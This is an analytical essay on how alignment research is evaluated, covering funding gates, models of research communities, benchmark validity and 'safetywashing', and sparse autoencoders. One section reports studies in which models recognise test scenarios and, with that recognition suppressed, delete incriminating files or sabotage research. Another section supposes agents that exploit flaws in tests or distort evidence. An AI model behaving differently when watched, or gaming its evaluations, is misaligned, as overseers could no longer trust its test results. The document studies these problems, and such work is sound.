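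Requiring an agenda to pass several weak tests is a poor substitute for one good test. A pass on the premature test multiplies the odds that an agenda is promising by 1.5, whereas a pass on the mature test multiplies them by 9. Even if the weak tests were independent, it would take six passes to provide as much evidence as one pass on the mature test, and fewer than one in a thousand promising agendas would pass all six.

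Drug companies may have run into this problem. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists could make and screen far more molecules. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley modelled the search for a drug as a series of imperfect tests. They found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and patient outcomes can matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how efficiently the company screens. They hypothesize that the industry's tests became faster but less informative.

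### The cost of false assurance

In the model so far, an agenda that leads nowhere costs only the money spent on it. In safety research, people may also rely on its methods. A company might release a dangerous system because a method that passed an early test detected no problems.

Suppose each unpromising agenda that passes the premature test causes an extra loss of L units because people trust it. These make up 18% of all agendas, so the gate's value falls by 0.18L. Without this loss, the gate adds at most 0.09. Once L reaches 0.5, half the cost of pursuing an agenda, the premature gate is not the best policy at any value of V.

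The mature gate remains better than no test at larger losses because only 9% of agendas are unpromising and still pass it. At V = 20, however, it becomes worse than no test once L exceeds about 6.9. The loss from a disaster caused by misplaced trust could easily be more than seven times the cost of a research project.

This assumes that people don't trust an agenda that nobody has tested. If they treat funding itself as an endorsement, the comparison can reverse. Pursuing everything would then create false assurance for 90% of agendas, and at V = 20 the premature gate would be better than no test if L exceeded about 0.85. The harm from false assurance can therefore count for or against a weak gate, depending on what leads people to trust the work.

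A funder can reduce this harm under either policy by treating an early pass as a reason to pursue an approach but not to accept it. This works only if the people who make release decisions observe the distinction, and they may be under pressure to ignore it.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

The value of pursuing an agenda also depends on what other researchers are doing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all choose that method and never find the structure, because only model building would have worked.

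Kitcher's argument depends on diminishing returns. In one version of his model, the chance that n researchers succeed with an approach is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited researchers and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as researchers are added. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that the two approaches can't both succeed.

Suppose p is 0.6 for the stronger approach and 0.3 for the weaker one, k is 0.2 for both, and there are ten researchers. If all ten work on the stronger approach, the group has a 51.9% chance of success. The tenth researcher adds only 1.8 percentage points, but would add 5.4 by moving to the weaker approach. The best division is seven researchers on the stronger approach and three on the weaker one, which raises the chance of success to 58.7%.

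Dividing the group doesn't always help. With these numbers, a group of four or fewer should stay together on the stronger approach. Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. A single dissenter can't help such a method much, but the head of a laboratory could by moving the whole team to it.

Researchers may split between approaches without anyone planning it. If they all want the same prize, and each person who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, an approach becomes less attractive as more people choose it. In the example, nine people would end up on the stronger approach and one on the weaker. This gives a 55.5% chance of success, which is worse than the best division but better than if everyone chose the approach that looks strongest.

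*Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research page at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that this kind of result is fragile. Ryan Muldoon and a colleague found that the models of Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens behaved quite differently when two of their main assumptions were slightly weakened. Kitcher recognised that real scientists don't know the probabilities exactly, but he thought a rough sense that too many people were using one method could take their place.

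Kitcher's example also assumes that everyone can tell whether a proposed structure is right, and this assumption matters more for alignment. It means the three researchers on the weaker approach can waste their time but can't mislead anyone. But a proposed safety method might look right when it isn't. Dividing the researchers in the example raises the chance of success by about seven percentage points. If a false success did as much harm as a real one did good, dividing them would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a false success by less than that.

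Nakajima (2026) shows in *The Shared Discovery Paradox* how a group can lose this variety by sharing what it knows. One of 16 boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers receives a clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, somebody finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool the clues and all open the box that looks best, they find it only 38% of the time. Even if they ignored the clues and opened eight different boxes, they would find it 50% of the time.

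Pooling the clues is still useful. If a coordinator uses them to choose the eight most likely boxes and sends one searcher to each, the group finds the prize 86% of the time. The harm comes from everyone acting on the same answer. Research funders could make this mistake if they all required agendas to pass the same premature test, because they would all drop the same ones. The harm depends on the evidence being weak, because with enough good clues the shared answer is nearly always right.

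### When a group gives up too soon

Unlike the searchers in Nakajima's example, who choose once, researchers choose repeatedly, and their choices determine what evidence they get next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied this with a "bandit" model, named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler can learn how often a machine pays only by playing it.

In the medical version of the story, doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and they don't know which. The true figure is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they think is better. The doctors then look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, update their confidence by Bayes' rule, and choose again.

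The drugs are so similar that a doctor who tries the better one on 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. Suppose a doctor who is 53% confident that the new drug is better sees only 480 successes with it. Bayes' rule lowers that confidence to 49%, and the doctor goes back to the old drug. The doctor has reasoned correctly, but even if the new drug is better, about one batch in ten will have 480 or fewer successes.

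The effect of an unlucky result depends on who else sees it. If every doctor sees every result, the same bad luck affects them all, and several may switch at once. Fewer doctors are then testing the new drug, so there is less new evidence to correct the error. Once they have all switched, they will keep using the old drug forever, even though it is worse, because its results provide no evidence about the new one.

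If the doctors are arranged in a ring, each sees only the results of two neighbours, so a bad batch of results affects at most three people. Doctors elsewhere continue to use the new drug, and their results can eventually persuade the others to return to it. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better drug.

Requiring research to pass a test too early can trap a field in the same way. When a funder stops an agenda, the researchers also stop producing the evidence that could have shown the decision was wrong.

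#### How often the effect appears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports the same simulations over a wider range of parameter values, with at least 10,000 runs per setting. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

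In Rosenstock and colleagues' model, limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. Otherwise it slows everyone down. A young research agenda may well have few researchers and little data, but Rosenstock and colleagues stress that nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

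Even when the effect occurs, they think other remedies are better than withholding data. Some researchers could be more stubborn or keep exploring an option that looks worse. The group could also require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. That minimum is itself a strict evaluation standard, but it protects young ideas because it applies to rejection as well as acceptance.

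*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran a similar model on a network whose connections changed over time, based on data about real social contacts. A few simulated groups agreed on the wrong answer, but only when everyone was connected to everyone else and the problem was hard. The realistic network, though, reached the right answer less often than most of the artificial networks in the study.

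Communication can also correct mistakes. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates two groups comparing the old phlogiston theory of burning with the oxygen theory. One group measured the gas that burning absorbed, and the other measured changes in mass, which gave much clearer evidence for oxygen. The group measuring gas continued to favour phlogiston when the groups shared only what each theory predicted, but both groups came to favour oxygen when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory.

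#### The ulcer example

Zollman's main historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, his study led researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause, and later won a Nobel Prize.

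Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers had been working on the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. They analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely included them in a list. By comparison, 145 used the word "acid" or a word containing it. Palmer could hardly have persuaded researchers to abandon a theory that almost none of them were pursuing. The search covered only one database and one language, but Radomski and colleagues also doubt that anyone will easily find a better example. The more people see a misleading result, the more chances there are for someone to notice what is wrong with it.

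Palmer's study is an example of a premature test. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting this kind of bacterium, so he would probably have found nothing whether or not the theory was right. Two researchers had already warned about the method in a paper that Palmer cited.

### What nobody can estimate yet

A funder applying these models to alignment would need several numbers that nobody can estimate reliably. One is the share of agendas that are promising. Few agendas have run long enough to succeed or fail, and many are meant for AI systems that don't exist yet. Two others are the value of success and the harm from false assurance. Both depend on how dangerous those systems turn out to be, and the harm also depends on how much people would rely on a method that doesn't work.

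Finding out how often promising agendas fail a given test is just as hard. Someone would have to follow agendas for years after they failed, and a gate prevents this by ending the work. Drug developers have the same difficulty, although they eventually learn which drugs regulators approve. Scannell and Bosley note that companies usually check an early test against the next test in the series and never directly measure how well most tests predict the final outcome.

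Nobody knows the inputs to the models of research communities either. To use Kitcher's model, a funder would need to know how much each extra researcher adds to an approach and whether two approaches are likely to fail for the same reason. To use Zollman's, the funder would need to know how different the rival approaches are, which is what the research is supposed to find out.

Alignment has no records comparable to those in some other fields. For example, Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, studied how structural biology laboratories divided nearly a million experimental trials among more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015.

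Having data doesn't guarantee good estimates. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which health workers in Rwanda said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis once the probability that the patient had it reached 52.5%. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold between 2.7% and 11.9%. The gap may arise because clinicians seem to find it worse to cause a death by treating someone unnecessarily than to allow one by withholding treatment. Funders may have a similar bias if they feel more responsible for a project that failed than for one they never supported.

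*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not generally hold for someone whose beliefs are a range of probabilities instead of a single number, at least under the existing theories of how such a person should decide. A funder with such beliefs can't assume that running one more free test is always wise.

Rough estimates can still be enough if the test is good. Suppose a funder can estimate only that an agenda's chance of success is between 2% and 20%, and that V is about 20. The mature test should change the decision anywhere in that range, so the funder can safely stop the work if the agenda fails the test. The premature test should change the decision only between 3.4% and 5.7%, and the funder can't tell whether the agenda falls there. To find out which kind of test it has, the funder would need to keep funding some agendas that fail it.

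## When alignment measures miss their target

The premature test in the funding model was weak, but it measured whether an agenda was promising. A test can also give precise, repeatable results about the wrong property, and running it on more examples won't fix that. Alignment research is especially prone to this problem because it studies properties such as honesty and harmlessness, which are hard to define and harder to observe.

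### From a score to a claim

Researchers studying truthfulness and deception often use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. One multiple-choice version measures how often a model picks the true answer over the false ones, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model will tell them the truth or whether it is honest.

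A model is truthful if what it says matches the world, and honest if what it says matches its own picture of the world. A model can get a question wrong without being dishonest if it absorbed a myth from its training data, while one that has the facts right can pass and still deceive people about something else. Anyone who treats a high score as evidence of honesty assumes that wrong answers come mostly from a tendency to mislead, and that a model that does well on quiz questions will also be candid about its own actions.

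Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that validity depends on the inference, not just on the test. The score and a set of assumptions must together imply the conclusion. They recommend that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. With TruthfulQA, researchers might be able to conclude only that the model can tell certain popular beliefs are false.

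If the model has not trained on the questions, and they are a random sample of some larger set, a score of 60% on 817 questions about misconceptions has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The score is then a precise estimate of how well the model answers questions about misconceptions, but not of its truthfulness on other kinds of questions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and narrowed these to 522 by automated screening. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

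About 78% of the articles defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, often measured properties with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

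These figures describe what the articles reported, so a benchmark with no stated evidence could still be good. Some questions also required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of contested definitions is therefore a rough figure.

Researchers can still measure a concept whose definition is contested. Bean and colleagues advise them to choose one definition, say what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately. They also warn against reusing convenient material. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on a benchmark built from its questions won't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

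### Whether alignment has fixed success criteria

Lotfi and colleagues, who worry that benchmarks cause researchers to drop ideas that would later find a use, think alignment has a deeper problem than careless definitions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a photograph shows a bird, or who won a game of Go, does not depend on who evaluates the program.
2. Whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people have to construct by deliberating, and still dispute.
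3. People who have not agreed on a goal cannot check whether a benchmark tracks it.
4. Decades of experience gave researchers reason to believe that higher scores on capability benchmarks went with real progress, but they have no such record for alignment.

Some researchers conclude that choosing alignment work mainly by benchmark will lead to fast progress on whichever measure caught on first, but that the field may never discover what it should have measured.

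The contrast with image recognition is less sharp than it looks. People chose the categories in image benchmarks, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks rested on assumptions about labels and cameras that later proved a poor fit for robots. Capability benchmarks are also said to measure vague properties such as "reasoning".

Many narrow safety properties can be checked. An investigator can find out whether an AI agent deleted an audit file, or whether a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, obtained the forbidden instructions. It is also possible to check whether events to which a model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The example of fairness, which Lotfi and colleagues use to support their argument, partly works against it. They cite a proof that several reasonable criteria of fairness cannot all hold at once. That proof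 was possible only because each criterion is exact, and the dispute is over which one to use.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that both kinds of question can be stated precisely, but they argue that in alignment, people have to choose the criterion. That seems right, but researchers may still be able to validate a measure before everyone agrees on the goal. Two researchers can agree that an agent should not delete audit files while disagreeing about what alignment is, much as two doctors can agree that a patient has tuberculosis without sharing a definition of health.

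The argument is stronger when someone concludes from a list of narrow properties that a system is aligned, or safe enough to release. A model could pass every check and still fail in a way nobody thought to test for. Whoever writes the list also has to decide how much each item matters, which no experiment will settle.

Critics could reply that the risk of missing the target makes careful measurement more important, which Lotfi and colleagues call the measurement objection. They could argue that safety needs more rigour than other research, and that calling its goals undefined could become an excuse for less. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and succeeded because researchers could evaluate it.

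Lotfi and colleagues answer that they want better metrics too. They accept unvalidated metrics as feedback, but object to using a metric as the main way to select research before anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. This is a reasonable rule for a funder. It is less helpful to a company that has to decide whether to release a model next month, since the company must rely on some measure. Someone also has to check the metric, which usually means using it for a while and comparing it with other evidence.

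### Safety scores that track general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was, which would be a failure of construct validity.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and exam questions. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of those scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%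 with each other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
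| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic and to have more dangerous knowledge, so TruthfulQA scores could rise even as models became riskier.

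The clearest example concerns calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The expected score is the sum of two terms. If a model says it is c confident and turns out to be right a fraction p of the time, they are:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the calibration error. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing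 two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

#### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once people optimise for it. TruthfulQA had a separate validity problem, because it was a doubtful measure of honesty even before anyone tried to raise its score.

Ren and colleagues describe two ways a measure can miss its target. In the first, researchers studying how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures initially used measures that corrected for a classifier's general ability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that tracked ability more closely. The second involves BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Its creators included questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Ren and colleagues criticise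 Google DeepMind for presenting good results on the clear questions as evidence of safety. They infer that instructions for using a benchmark offer little protection against misuse, and recommend benchmarks that do not reward capability.

#### What the correlations can show

A benchmark may correlate strongly with capabilities and still measure the right property, because some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. For instance, a model that understands its instructions might cause fewer accidents. In that case, the correlation would mainly suggest that the problem will shrink without special effort. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too.

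Correlations across models are also weak evidence of what a method does to a single model. Ren and colleagues classify two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and QuALITY, as capability tests because stronger models answer more of them correctly. But people who study how to supervise advanced AI can use such questions to measure how much a method helps a weaker judge, rather than the model's own accuracy. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to hold the model fixed less often as a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust companies' headline figures, but it doesn't invalidate a careful experiment that holds the model fixed.

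Ren and colleagues go much further than their results when they conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". Their results show that verbal arguments are bad at predicting which benchmarks will track capability, but not that theorists are bad at identifying which dangers matter. They also left out areas with no well-established benchmarks, including work on making models transparent and on detecting hidden triggers. A funder who followed their standard strictly would have trouble recognising a new area.

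#### Later evidence

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models more similarly, as they should, than benchmarks that claim to measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems.

Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often disagreed with others of the same kind. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although some of these correlations were negative. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models in much the same way. This suggests that researchers had not thoroughly validated capability measures either.

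In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

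Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Two safety tests can therefore agree because, for example, they both use another language model as the judge.

Some benchmarks worked as intended. A model could do well on early tests of whether models refused harmful requests by refusing everything. Researchers responded with tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores, so the new tests measured something the old ones missed.

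Safety benchmarks may also agree only weakly because "bias" covers several largely unrelated properties, in which case two good tests of different kinds of bias should disagree. Desai and colleagues do not claim that low correlations show the benchmarks are badly made. Their results are a stronger reason to stop quoting one test as a measure of bias in general.

### When a model recognises a test

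A benchmark can measure the right behaviour and still mislead if a model behaves differently when it is not being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its AI model, describes an unusually well-documented case.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that offered it a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting files that would expose its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in none. However, in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

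Researchers at Anthropic looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that might represent this recognition. They found some by comparing its activity after a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with its activity after one introducing a real scenario, and others by using sparse autoencoders. They then suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through the scenarios.

Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it take misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most of the others, the rate was 1–5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random components with the same force. The model still took no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

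The experiment can't establish that the model's true rate of misalignment was 8%. That figure comes from suppressing whichever pattern had the largest effect. It would be too high if the suppression also damaged the model's reasoning or weakened some of its ethical caution, and too low if the model could still partly recognise the tests.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some of the improvement over Sonnet 4, and that some of it was real. Results from other scenarios support this. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing this recognition raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

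A model could produce this pattern without plotting. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is the cause, the original score is a poor guide to how the model behaves without that reminder.

A perfect score can quickly lose its value as a model recognises more of the scenarios as tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real, and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 100 scenarios, its chance of a perfect score is about 0.003%, so getting one would be excellent evidence against this kind of misalignment. If it recognises 80 of them, the chance rises to 12%, and if it recognises 95, to 59%. The scenarios and scoring are the same in each case, but a perfect score in the last one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

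Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5 for deception, also could not rule out that the low rates it found were partly due to the model recognising the tests. Anthropic did not publish full results for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from three extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the model clearly recognised the tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. This left readers with less information, but a reassuring figure could have misled them.

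In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Automated alignment research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, including alignment research. This makes measurement errors matter more, because AI agents can try far more ideas against a score than people can.

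In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they have a clear metric, such as how often a model flatters its users. In empirical science, they judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, then test their interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts much of the work on defining agency, identifying threats and planning an overall strategy for safety as conceptual.

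Research that people can evaluate is easier to automate. Developers can train an AI system directly on a score, and even if they don't, they can see which attempts worked and build on them. Carlsmith is therefore most concerned about conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate, though he says it is not yet clear that it will be much harder to automate in practice. Deciding what a score should measure is partly conceptual work. Agents could get much better at lowering a measured rate of deception while people hardly understand any better what that rate means.

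Suppose agents propose many ways to make a model more honest, and each proposal's score is its real effect plus an unrelated error. The effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, half of the winner's score is then real. The best of ten proposals has a score of about 2.2 and a real effect of about 1.1, while the best of 1,000 has a score of about 4.6 and a real effect of about 2.3. The extra attempts are worth making, but the more there are, the more the winner's score overstates its real effect.

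Now suppose that one proposal in 100 exploits a flaw in the test, perhaps by making the model better at recognising it. This adds 10 points to the score without making the model more honest. With ten proposals, there is a 90% chance that none exploits the flaw. With 1,000, about ten will, and one of those will almost certainly win. Its score will be about 12, but its real effect will be only about 1.1, no better than the agents would get by picking the best of ten proposals that don't exploit the flaw, despite making 100 times as many attempts.

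These numbers are invented, and in practice people might notice that a score of 12 was suspiciously high. Carlsmith worries that this kind of inspection will be harder when the researchers are AI systems. People reading a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do sound work, but they may not have similar evidence about an AI system. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent research to learn from. Experts disagree about which those are, so a company trying to match the best human researchers would first have to decide whose opinion of "best" to use.

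Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks building a trustworthy automated researcher mainly takes empirical work of a kind scientists are used to judging. Those automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as biology, though he warns their solutions might arrive too late.

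His plan has a weak point, which he partly acknowledges. Testing whether a method helps people judge conceptual research requires conceptual questions with known answers, and few exist. Researchers can test the method on questions from other fields and hope that the results carry over, but then they rely on another proxy. He also points out that an AI system with hidden aims could deliberately distort the evidence, and a system that can recognise tests could do so more easily.

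An easy precaution is to keep a second set of scenarios that the agents never see and use it to check the winning proposal, as DARPA did with its speech recordings. This catches a proposal that works only on particular questions, but not one that exploits a flaw the two sets share, such as an artificial style that makes them recognizable as tests. A useful check would therefore have to differ from the original test in its format and source as well as its questions.

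## Interpretability: from unchecked explanations to proxy tasks

A model that recognises tests may pass them without being safe, so it would help to look inside it and see why it passed. Interpretability researchers want to make that possible, but their explanations can be wrong too, and for years people often accepted an explanation because it looked right.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

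A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a small bird as a junco, and the map highlights the bird. The explanation looks convincing, but the person judging it already knows where the bird is.

The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "junco" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers invented methods that produce cleaner maps. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network.

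In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting near the output and working back, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change a lot when the trained weights are replaced. The plain gradient maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

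In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. A network can memorise wrong labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If the explanation of a diagnosis stays the same, it can't be about the link between the scan and the disease.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like these outlines, and people had mistaken an object's outline, such as a bird's, for an explanation of the network's decision.

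Integrated gradients, another popular method, multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird remained visible after the scrambling. Anyone judging the map by eye would have missed that its record of which pixels counted for or against the decision had changed almost immediately.

This was a good test for a young field because it was easy to run and needed no agreed definition of a good explanation. A failure was informative at any stage of development, since a map that doesn't depend on a network's weights can't help anyone debug the network. A pass was much less informative because a method can pass by producing noise once the weights are randomized, as gradient maps do on a simple model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore offered the test as a way to rule out particular uses of a method, and said it was not a verdict on existing methods.

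The methods that failed had done well on earlier measures, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling, which gave designers a hint about why the other methods had failed. Researchers still use the test on their own methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

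Explanations of language models were just as easy to over-read. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model described how to get to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced a fact. Later work suggested that it had instead added a new, much stronger one. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda still admires the original paper, but thinks it shows how often several explanations fit the same result.

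### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units inside a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders became popular from 2023 as a way to find cleaner pieces. The basic version works as follows:

1. A researcher runs a language model on some text and records the activity at one layer. This is a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.
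3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from that list: x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Each entry in h controls how much of one fixed pattern, or component, goes into the mixture.
4. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to reduce the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the entries in h. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, and the number λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a sparser list. Typically, between 20 and 200 components out of tens of thousands are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each component most strongly and write a short description of it, often with a language model's help.

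Researchers had no list of the model's true concepts to check against, so most compared designs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity at a given level of sparsity. This accuracy was easy to measure, and new designs kept improving it.

### Why a better trade-off can come with worse concepts

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited components could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active at a time. It would have a separate component for every state of the model, like a dictionary with an entry for every possible sentence, so nobody would learn anything from it despite its perfect score.

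A subtler problem arises when one concept includes another. Suppose a text about a pig produces one unit of activity in a "mammal" direction and one in a "pig" direction at right angles to it. An autoencoder with a component for each can reconstruct this exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. A single component pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it equally well with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "pig" component that also represents being a mammal, and a "mammal" component that is inactive for pigs.

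Researchers call this "feature absorption". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a component for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. Someone who used it as a detector would get unpredictable gaps, caused partly by the training objective.

They therefore trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise people's professions partly from their gender. The tester switches off the 20 autoencoder components most closely linked to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions, as it should if the components separate the two concepts cleanly.

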